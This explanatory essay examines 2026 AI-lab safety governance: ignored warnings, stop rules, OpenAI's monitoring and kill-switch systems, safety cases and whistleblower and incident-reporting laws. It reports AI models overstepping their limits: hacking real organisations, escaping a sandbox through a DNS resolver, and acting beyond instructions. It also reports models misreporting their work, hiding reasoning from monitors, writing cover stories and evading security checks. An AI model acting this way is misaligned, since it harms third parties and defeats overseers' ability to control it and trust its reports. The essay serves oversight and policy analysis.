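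In *"Why Didn't Somebody Tell Me?"* (2004), Keil and colleagues asked participants to imagine working on a failing software project and to say whether they would tell their superiors. The answers depended partly on how receptive the organisation was to bad news and whether the superior could find out about the problem in some other way. An employee who expects an independent test to expose a fault has little to gain from hiding it.

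What people say in such role-plays may be a poor guide to what they would do. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange, an experimenter asked 149 students to persuade their friends to take part in a frightening and plainly unethical study, and gave them a simple way to report him to an ethics committee. About 77% did as he asked, and only 9% reported him. When the researchers described the situation to a different group of students, 65% predicted they would report him.

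If the same gap exists in companies, surveys of whether employees would raise a safety concern will be far too reassuring. A count of the concerns employees have actually raised is better evidence, but a low count could mean either that staff have found few problems or that they have stopped mentioning them.

The public record contains little direct evidence that OpenAI employees stayed silent about safety concerns. The team that saw the board in May may have kept quiet, told a manager who did nothing, or seen no reason to tell anyone. The company has internal channels for safety concerns, and the best-documented complaints come from employees who spoke up.

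### Warnings that arrive and change nothing

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures. The New York Times published this account on 29 September 2026, and DT Next and The Straits Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026) reprinted it.

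The account relies on messages that the newspaper's reporters saw and on unnamed employees who were not authorised to speak publicly. Because the reporters saw the employees' concerns in writing, it is hard to doubt that someone raised them. The article paraphrases the executives' answer without naming them, so readers cannot check the answer's tone or what else it contained. The article discloses that The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Both companies deny the claims.

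OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety and took any reports or concerns seriously. He said it had internal channels for raising safety issues, had slowed some development, and recognised that it needed to improve its security practices faster. In the remarks the article reports, he neither denied nor explained the exchange with the two employees.

If the account is accurate, the executives did not address the employees' concern about the chance of harm and the company's ability to notice it. Their reported reply was about the cost of delay, and nothing in it suggests that they had weighed that cost against an estimate of the danger.

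The e-mails are the clearest evidence that a release date affected how OpenAI treated a warning in this case. They do not explain the decision of 27 June, because the employees wrote them earlier and about monitoring in general. A deadline could still have contributed to the breach without influencing the on-call staff. If the company put off better monitoring to keep its schedule, the schedule may have helped the breach go undetected in July. This is only an inference, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which improvements the employees wanted or whether those would have detected the agents.

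In *Blowing the Whistle on Troubled Software Projects* (2001), which drew on the experience of auditors, Keil and Daniel Robey called managers' failure to respond to bad news the "deaf effect". A manager shows it by failing to hear a warning, ignoring it, or overruling it to continue a failing project. The term can be unfair, because some warnings are wrong and a manager who overrules one may still have listened to it. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by writing scenarios in which the project really is in trouble.

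In one such experiment, reported in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), Michael Cuellar, Keil and Roy Johnson asked participants to decide whether to continue a project after someone had reported serious problems. Participants took the report more seriously, and were less willing to continue, when the person reporting the problems seemed credible. In *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (2016), Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur found that decision-makers also paid more attention to a messenger they saw as a partner than to one they saw as an opponent.

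People in these experiments had no launch date to defend and no long history with the messenger. In a real company, having both would probably make the effect stronger. The findings also suggest that safety staff who object to several releases may come to look like opponents of the launch team, so their next objection carries less weight even if it is better founded.

Outside researchers told the Times about a similar experience. In July the security company Hacktron used a rival's AI model to find a way into OpenAI's systems and reported it to OpenAI. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. One of them said OpenAI had seemed angry with them. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 for reporting the flaw.

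In September researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a bug that could expose a user's ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst there, said the report languished in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were responsive. OpenAI then fixed the bug. Its spokesperson said the company acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers had raised. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI acted immediately once the right engineers heard about the bug, but someone without friends at the company might have waited much longer.

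OpenAI's leaders sometimes act on such concerns. In late September the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. By then it had been through a damaging public incident and had just paused training of its most advanced models, so managers had fresh reasons to believe the researchers. The employees who complained about monitoring before July could not point to such an incident.

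### Signals nobody was looking for

Some signals never become warnings because nobody has set up a way to detect them. After the breach, OpenAI examined millions of past training and evaluation runs for signs of misbehaviour. Cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should have kept separate, had risen sharply.

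All of this information was in OpenAI's records before July. The company could find it after the breach because it then knew what to search for. Staff who measured only the overall rate of unauthorised communication would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that nothing was getting worse.

A monitoring team with limited time could have started with the runs on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, because an agent that cannot succeed honestly has more reason to look for another way. The team could have identified these runs without reading any agent's reasoning. ExploitGym's creators had suspected that some of its tasks were impossible, and 198 of the 898 were unsolved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

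Anthropic also found out late. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest incident was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

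Google has revealed that its advanced AI escaped a testing environment and attacked other computer systems without the company's knowledge, according to the Times. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Meta has said its models hacked real-world systems during pre-release tests.

These cases weaken the idea that OpenAI's failures were unique. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its approach to safety, told the Times that very bad security and sloppy training had made the problem "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, but that other AI companies were not much better. The Times counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked or tried to breach organisations or had otherwise misbehaved without instructions, more than are known for any other company.

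Known incidents are a poor basis for ranking companies, though, because the count depends on how hard each company looks. Suppose one company has 20 incidents and detects 10% of them, while another has five and detects 80%. The first would report two incidents and the second four, so the company with fewer incidents would look twice as bad. A rise in one company's count is also ambiguous. In September OpenAI looked back through its records and found further cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed at the time. These added to its total but didn't mean that its models had become worse.

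METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such events systematically, whether or not a law requires reporting, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. A log would also need to record how many runs the company had examined, because four incidents in 1,000 runs would otherwise look the same as four in a million.

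## Who can stop a release or a training run, and by what rule

When something is going wrong, a company's staff need stop authority, the recognised right to halt a release, a test or a running system without first getting agreement from the people responsible for the schedule. They also need a rule for using it, because someone who receives an alert at three in the morning has little time to work out what colleagues would want.

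### The parts of a stop rule

A stop rule needs a trigger that the company has fixed in advance, because people who choose the trigger after seeing a result can always decide that the result is not bad enough. The rule should name a person who may order the stop, since a group can spend hours working out whose decision it is. It should also set a deadline for the decision and a default that applies if no one decides by then. Before any stop, the company should settle what must be true for work to restart and who confirms it. Otherwise impatience to resume will influence both choices.

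NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters had several of these parts, but the manager who imposed it could also waive it, and did so for flight after flight.

*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) applies a similar test to any organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses AI. For outsiders to check its claim that someone can stop the work, the organisation must provide a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that people have used or tested. McKee also wants the person in control to have something to lose by failing to act.

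Companies can use drills to test whether staff can stop a training run within a set time limit. If staff succeed in all of 30 realistic drills, the company can be 95% confident that they would fail less than about 10% of the time (3/30, by the statistical "rule of three").

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI published a rule of this kind on 18 August 2026, four weeks after discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The rule depends on a monitoring system with several stages. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing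 power needed to run the models.

The rule contains two separate 30-minute periods. OpenAI's goal is for the monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of picking up concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for an hour after the system picked it up, plus the time needed to carry out the pause, without OpenAI missing either target.

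On-call staff let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June, apparently because they wanted a reason before stopping it. The August rule would instead require them to justify letting the test continue.

Suppose, with invented figures, that staff receive 100 serious alerts in a year, of which five are real. Within 30 minutes they can confirm one of the five and dismiss 60 of the 95 false ones, which leaves 39 uncertain. If they pause a run only after confirming the danger, they pause once and let four real breaches continue. If they pause unless they have dismissed the alert, they pause 40 times and let none continue, but 35 of those pauses are unnecessary, almost nine for each additional breach they stop. The second rule is worth using if a pause loses an hour of computing time and a breach damages another company, but not if each pause ruins a week's work.

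After pausing dozens of runs for false alarms, staff may also become readier to call a doubtful alert false. The word "conclusively" gives some protection against this, but OpenAI's published description does not define a false positive. An alert is false only if the activity did not happen or someone had permitted it. The responders on 27 June traced their alert to a hacking test. The scan was real, and agents were using a software server in ways nobody had authorised, but someone in the responders' position might still call the alert a false positive because its source was known.

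Other parts of the rule were unfinished that summer. Three teams receive the page, and the published rule does not name who decides when they disagree. In its 26 August technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it still had to clarify who may pause or end an activity and who approves resuming it. Staff who were paged could end an experiment, and the company was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered.

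### The run of 20 September

OpenAI had to use the rule a month after publishing it. Zinner (2026) retells what happened in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, drawing on OpenAI's incident report. OpenAI had given a research model biographical details and clues from a blog post and asked it to identify the author. The model was working in a sandbox meant to keep it off the live internet. Its search tool kept returning irrelevant material, and the sandbox blocked its attempts to reach search engines directly. But it could still reach the resolver, the service that turns domain names into network addresses, and through it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot.

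The model tested the route by asking for the capital of France. After getting the right answer, it sent 18 more questions. It used 14 to pass on clues about the author and four to ask for help running web searches, loading pages or escaping the sandbox another way. The known harm was slight, but those four questions show how a small escape could have led to a larger one while the run continued.

The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, half the time the goal allows. The run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, as a sandbox escape presumably would, staff were about two hours late.

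A human reviewer acknowledged the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that an automatic shutdown had failed to happen, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped." Companies install automatic stops partly to protect against human hesitation, but here staff seem to have hesitated because the automatic stop did not work. People who rely on an automatic stop need to know that they should stop the run themselves if it fails.

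Guidelines that OpenAI published eight days later recommend pausing a training run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026). But on 20 September somebody had acknowledged the alert. Under such a rule, a reviewer who clicks "acknowledge" and goes to consult a colleague cancels the automatic pause without deciding whether the run should continue. It would be safer to keep the countdown to the pause running until a named person records a decision to continue and the reason for it.

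On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an ID, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before generating output. When Control Room receives an order to stop a job, it refuses further requests from that ID, whatever the job's own code does. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request, so research stops instead of continuing unsupervised.

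According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Much of the delay on 20 September seems to have come before anyone made that decision, and a faster shutdown would not have shortened that part. The monitoring system can also trigger a stop itself, which could save far more time if OpenAI trusts it to do so without a person's approval.

### How the pauses of 2026 ended

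After a serious incident, a company may have to stop many runs at once. OpenAI responded to the July breach by pausing its frontier models in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could safely resume. When it moved work on its Astra models to more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research.

OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned runs were still on hold on 18 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had restarted the largest run on 28 August. Anthropic reported its own halt on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

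| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August pause | The Hugging Face breach, and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, evidence from smaller runs |
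| OpenAI, September pause | The run of 20 September | Training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | Escape tests by AI agents, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Anthropic, summer halt | Reported a month after it disclosed the three breaches | External hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear |
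| Anthropic, winter delay | No incident; it wanted stronger safeguards first | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Satisfactory progress on security by January |

OpenAI's September training pause ended on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. The company repaired the weaknesses and resumed training.

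The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while concealing their activity from its monitors. There may still be routes that take more effort to exploit, and others that would set off an alert. Routes that set off an alert are tolerable only if somebody then stops the run promptly, which nobody did on 20 September.

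Repairing the flaws that a test uncovers does not reveal how many remain. A company could estimate the remainder by setting two teams to search independently. If one finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly

n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose the first team finds ten flaws and the second finds eight, four of which the first team also found. The estimated total is 20, and the teams have found 14 different flaws between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because some flaws will be hard for both teams to find, especially if both use the same AI model. Even so, a company could set a maximum for this estimate before testing begins, and restart only once repeated tests put the estimate below that maximum.

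A count of repairs is less useful, because it shows how much work engineers have done but not how much remains. For example, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers.

Anthropic has set a date for resuming its own work, and says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Setting a date lets staff plan and keeps the delay from continuing only because nobody has decided to end it. But the date becomes another deadline, and when it arrives, engineers who think the safeguards are inadequate may have to justify a further delay.

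Zinner asks whether a laboratory that has lost control of a model should alone decide when to try again. In its account, OpenAI mentions no outside approval for its restart. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

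### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, to handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, the company said it had cancelled the release.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, whose account thezvi quotes at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was worse in two respects than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched less than four weeks earlier. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used external tools and services even where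 this might be unsafe.

When an agent exceeds its instructions, a false report makes matters worse because the user may never check what the agent did. An honest report at least lets the user discover the problem and perhaps undo the damage.

Even a rare fault of this kind is serious in long tasks. If a model exceeds its authority at one step in 1,000, the chance that it does so at least once in a 200-step task is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Customers who want an agent to work for hours without supervision would encounter this regularly.

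Rai reports that Jain told the newspaper that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, but OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk that the model would do something unsafe or unauthorised.

The same trait can produce both results. In July OpenAI described another model that could work towards an objective for a long time. Earlier models stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. During a test in which it improved the training of a small language model, staff told it to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit results to the code-sharing site GitHub.

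Developers can try to separate useful persistence from the dangerous kind by rewarding a model for trying every permitted method and then asking before it goes further. But an agent that asks more often takes more of its user's time, and users may come to approve its requests without reading them.

Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on communicating what it had done. In the remarks the press reported, Jain gave no scores and did not say how high the bar was, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a simple way to catch a decline, but the standard falls if the predecessor was worse than earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised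 attacks in simulations.

The decision seems commercially difficult because OpenAI gave up a new product just before an event at which it has often presented them. Other circumstances made it easier. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi argued that the company could do without another update so soon after the last. OpenAI had also just paused training after the escape of 20 September, so another incident would have been unusually embarrassing. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users.

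Despite the cancellation, OpenAI hopes to give the same base model further reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. In mid-November it still described GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back. Astra's successors are more likely to behave better if the faults came from the later training, which OpenAI can redo, than if they came from the base model, which it plans to keep.

### Safety cases before training

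Withdrawing a finished model cannot prevent harm that occurs during training or testing, and the Hugging Face breach happened during testing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some of this earlier risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold during development, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk at that stage, whether or not it plans to release the model. In September 2026 OpenAI also promised to respond whenever going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", if necessary by slowing or stopping work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. The promise's wording does not specify who judges whether a risk is unacceptable, or on what evidence.

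A safety case could supply some of the missing detail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as deploying it. Whoever wants to proceed has to make the case, so missing evidence counts against proceeding.

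For the run of 20 September, the main claim might have been that the model could not reach the internet. To support it, engineers would have had to list every service the model could contact and show that none led outside. The sandbox's block on search engines would have been relevant but insufficient, because the resolver was still open. A reviewer could have asked about the resolver before the run started. But if the engineers had left it off the list, the case might have looked complete and given everyone false confidence.

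OpenAI set out guidelines for such documents on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

The technical advice is that developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track whether it recognises when it is being tested, and set thresholds for blocking it if it does. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they should also use versions of the model from partway through training to attack their own sandboxes, and store records of its actions where nobody can alter them. Storing them this way makes it harder for an agent to hide what it did and for people to change the records by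 accident.

Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. According to 杨, the reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If three reviewers judge independently and each spots a serious flaw 60% of the time, at least one will veto a flawed run about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). If each also wrongly rejects 10% of sound runs, together they will block about 27% of sound runs (1 − 0.9³).

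Reviewers who read the same document and discuss it beforehand are unlikely to judge independently, so both percentages would be lower in practice. Some reviewers also want the run to go ahead. OpenAI's guidelines address this by holding the senior managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. How well that works depends on what else the managers are rewarded for, since one whose bonus depends mostly on a model's abilities will still have a reason to find the safety case convincing.

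These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers. OpenAI has since begun to enforce part of them. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case. This prevents researchers from skipping the safety case, but its value still depends on how critically someone read it.

### Models that stay inside the company

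On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said researchers had found these models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

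The sources are unnamed, and Mills does not say how many of the companies' other employees share their view. Two dozen people can show that a serious dispute exists, but they may be unrepresentative, since worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. The report also includes no test results that outsiders could examine.

Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, software that reads a model's written reasoning may never raise the alert that starts the 30-minute clock. OpenAI's August system also inspects the model's internal activity and its actions, which should make it harder to evade, but the company has not shown that these checks would catch a model that was hiding something.

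An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. The article does not list them. The spokesperson may have meant the safety reviews between stages that OpenAI had described six days earlier in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The main safeguards differ by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against both misuse and misalignment when the public uses it.

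Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Withholding a model keeps it from customers who might use it to commit crimes, but does little to stop it from exceeding its instructions while working for the company's own staff. Employees may give it access to private code and internal systems, and it may help build its successors. A company that cancels a release still has to decide who inside the company may use the model, with what tools and under whose supervision. It may feel less pressure to decide carefully, because no launch date requires a decision and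 no customer will report a fault.

The remaining option is to limit training itself. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and stay within them until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that one of the measures would be perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. For a passage of N tokens,

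perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better predictions lower the figure, so the limit would be a minimum.

Developers can measure perplexity with little computation during pretraining, before a model has learned to act as an agent, but they would have to agree on the test text and how to divide it into tokens, since both affect the result. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, which may be why Pachocki wants other measurements as well. He has not said what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

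## Checks from outside the company

According to the New York Times, the two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring wrote to executives who had a release schedule to keep. A warning passed up through management usually ends up with someone responsible for the launch. Employees can avoid this by taking the warning to someone outside the company who has no stake in the launch.

A second route for warnings, outside the company, helps even if every manager is honest. Suppose a warning must go through three managers, each of whom passes it on 80% of the time. It reaches the top about 51% of the time (0.8³). If the employee can also use an independent outside route that works half the time, the chance that at least one route succeeds rises to about 76%. The outsider must still understand the warning and be able to act on it, and few existing routes lead to anyone who can stop a release.

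### Protection for employees who speak up

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger, or silencing them by contract. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

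Employees may make such a report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a suitable colleague with power to investigate, but journalists are not on the list. If an employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Developers with annual revenue above $500m must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the person who used it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused in a report does not see it. This would get a concern past the executives who control the schedule, but perhaps too late. If directors see reports only once a quarter, the average delay is about six and a half weeks, roughly the time between the first sighting of the agents'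 message board at OpenAI and the breach.

The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a software server might not qualify, even if they were the first to see agents misusing it. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of the law, but the danger they want to report may not violate any law.

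The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains similar whistleblower protections but not California's rule on the burden of proof. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower section.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more people than California's law, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. People may report directly to an authority, and may go public if the authority fails to act or the danger is imminent. However, the directive only protects reports of breaches of EU law, whereas California also protects reports of dangers when no rule has been broken.

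US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related violations, security weaknesses or a failure to respond to a substantial danger, and let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025.

### Compulsory incident reports

Employees may stay silent even when the law protects them, so legislators have also required companies to report. California acted first, followed by New York and then Illinois, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*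 gives the same date for the Illinois act.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds specific reporting deadlines for companies that sign it.

| Law | Who is covered | What they report | To whom | By when | Maximum penalty |
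|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
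| Illinois SB 315 | The same developers as in California | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one occurred | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
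| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who learn of breaches through their work | Breaches of EU law (a right, with no duty to report) | The employer, an authority or, in some cases, the public | No deadline for the person; feedback normally within three months | Set by each member state |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The states' financial penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with revenue above $500m.

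The states share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Most near misses therefore need no report. Under the EU code, companies should include near-miss data connected with a serious incident, and a near miss may be a reason to update a model's risk report.

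The state penalties are small compared with the cost of delaying a product. The delay in the earlier invented example would cost $20m, twenty times California's maximum penalty for one violation. New York originally set its limits at $10m and $30m but later cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. By contrast, a company with a turnover of $20bn could face an EU fine of up to $600m.

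The public will learn little from the American reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. CalMatters (2025) points out that readers will not be able to tell which models pose a threat. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### Two incidents the laws may miss

OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Under the EU code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July 2026, so its report would have been due by 25 July.

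It is doubtful that the European duty applied. OpenAI says the main driver of the breach was a research model it never put on the market, and The Next Web notes that Article 55 duties apply only once a model is on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

*Recital 115*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, gives some support for a wider reading. It refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and the code covers "the entire model lifecycle". But a recital only helps courts interpret an act and cannot override its articles. The texts are consistent if the duty covers the development of models that reach the market, but that would still leave out a prototype that never does. The duty might still apply through another model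 involved in the breach, if that model was already on the market.

California's law has the opposite weakness, because it can cover unreleased models but sets a high threshold for harm. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The breach caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing public suggests it caused $1bn of damage.

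Deception is the remaining ground on which the law might have required a report. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. The law exempts deception in a test designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI had designed this test to elicit hacking. A regulator could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the breach, while OpenAI could answer that the breach had not materially increased catastrophic risk. Because the reports are confidential, the public cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI filed one.

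In the second incident, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites the delay in telling officials as a reason not to trust the company blindly.

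More than half of those twelve weeks passed before OpenAI knew. Only better monitoring could have shortened that period, because the reporting deadlines in the table start when the company finds out. Even if OpenAI discovered the problem on the last day of August, it then took ten days to report it, twice the EU code's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI would have met California's 15-day limit only if it found out on or after 26 August.

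Opening the files would probably not count as a critical safety incident under California law unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI. Even if it did, the report would go to an office in California. None of the incident-reporting laws in the table requires the developer to tell the owner of the system its agent entered, though privacy and computer-crime laws may impose separate duties. A duty to notify the owner promptly would have helped Australia more, because the owner can block the route the agent used and check what else it accessed.

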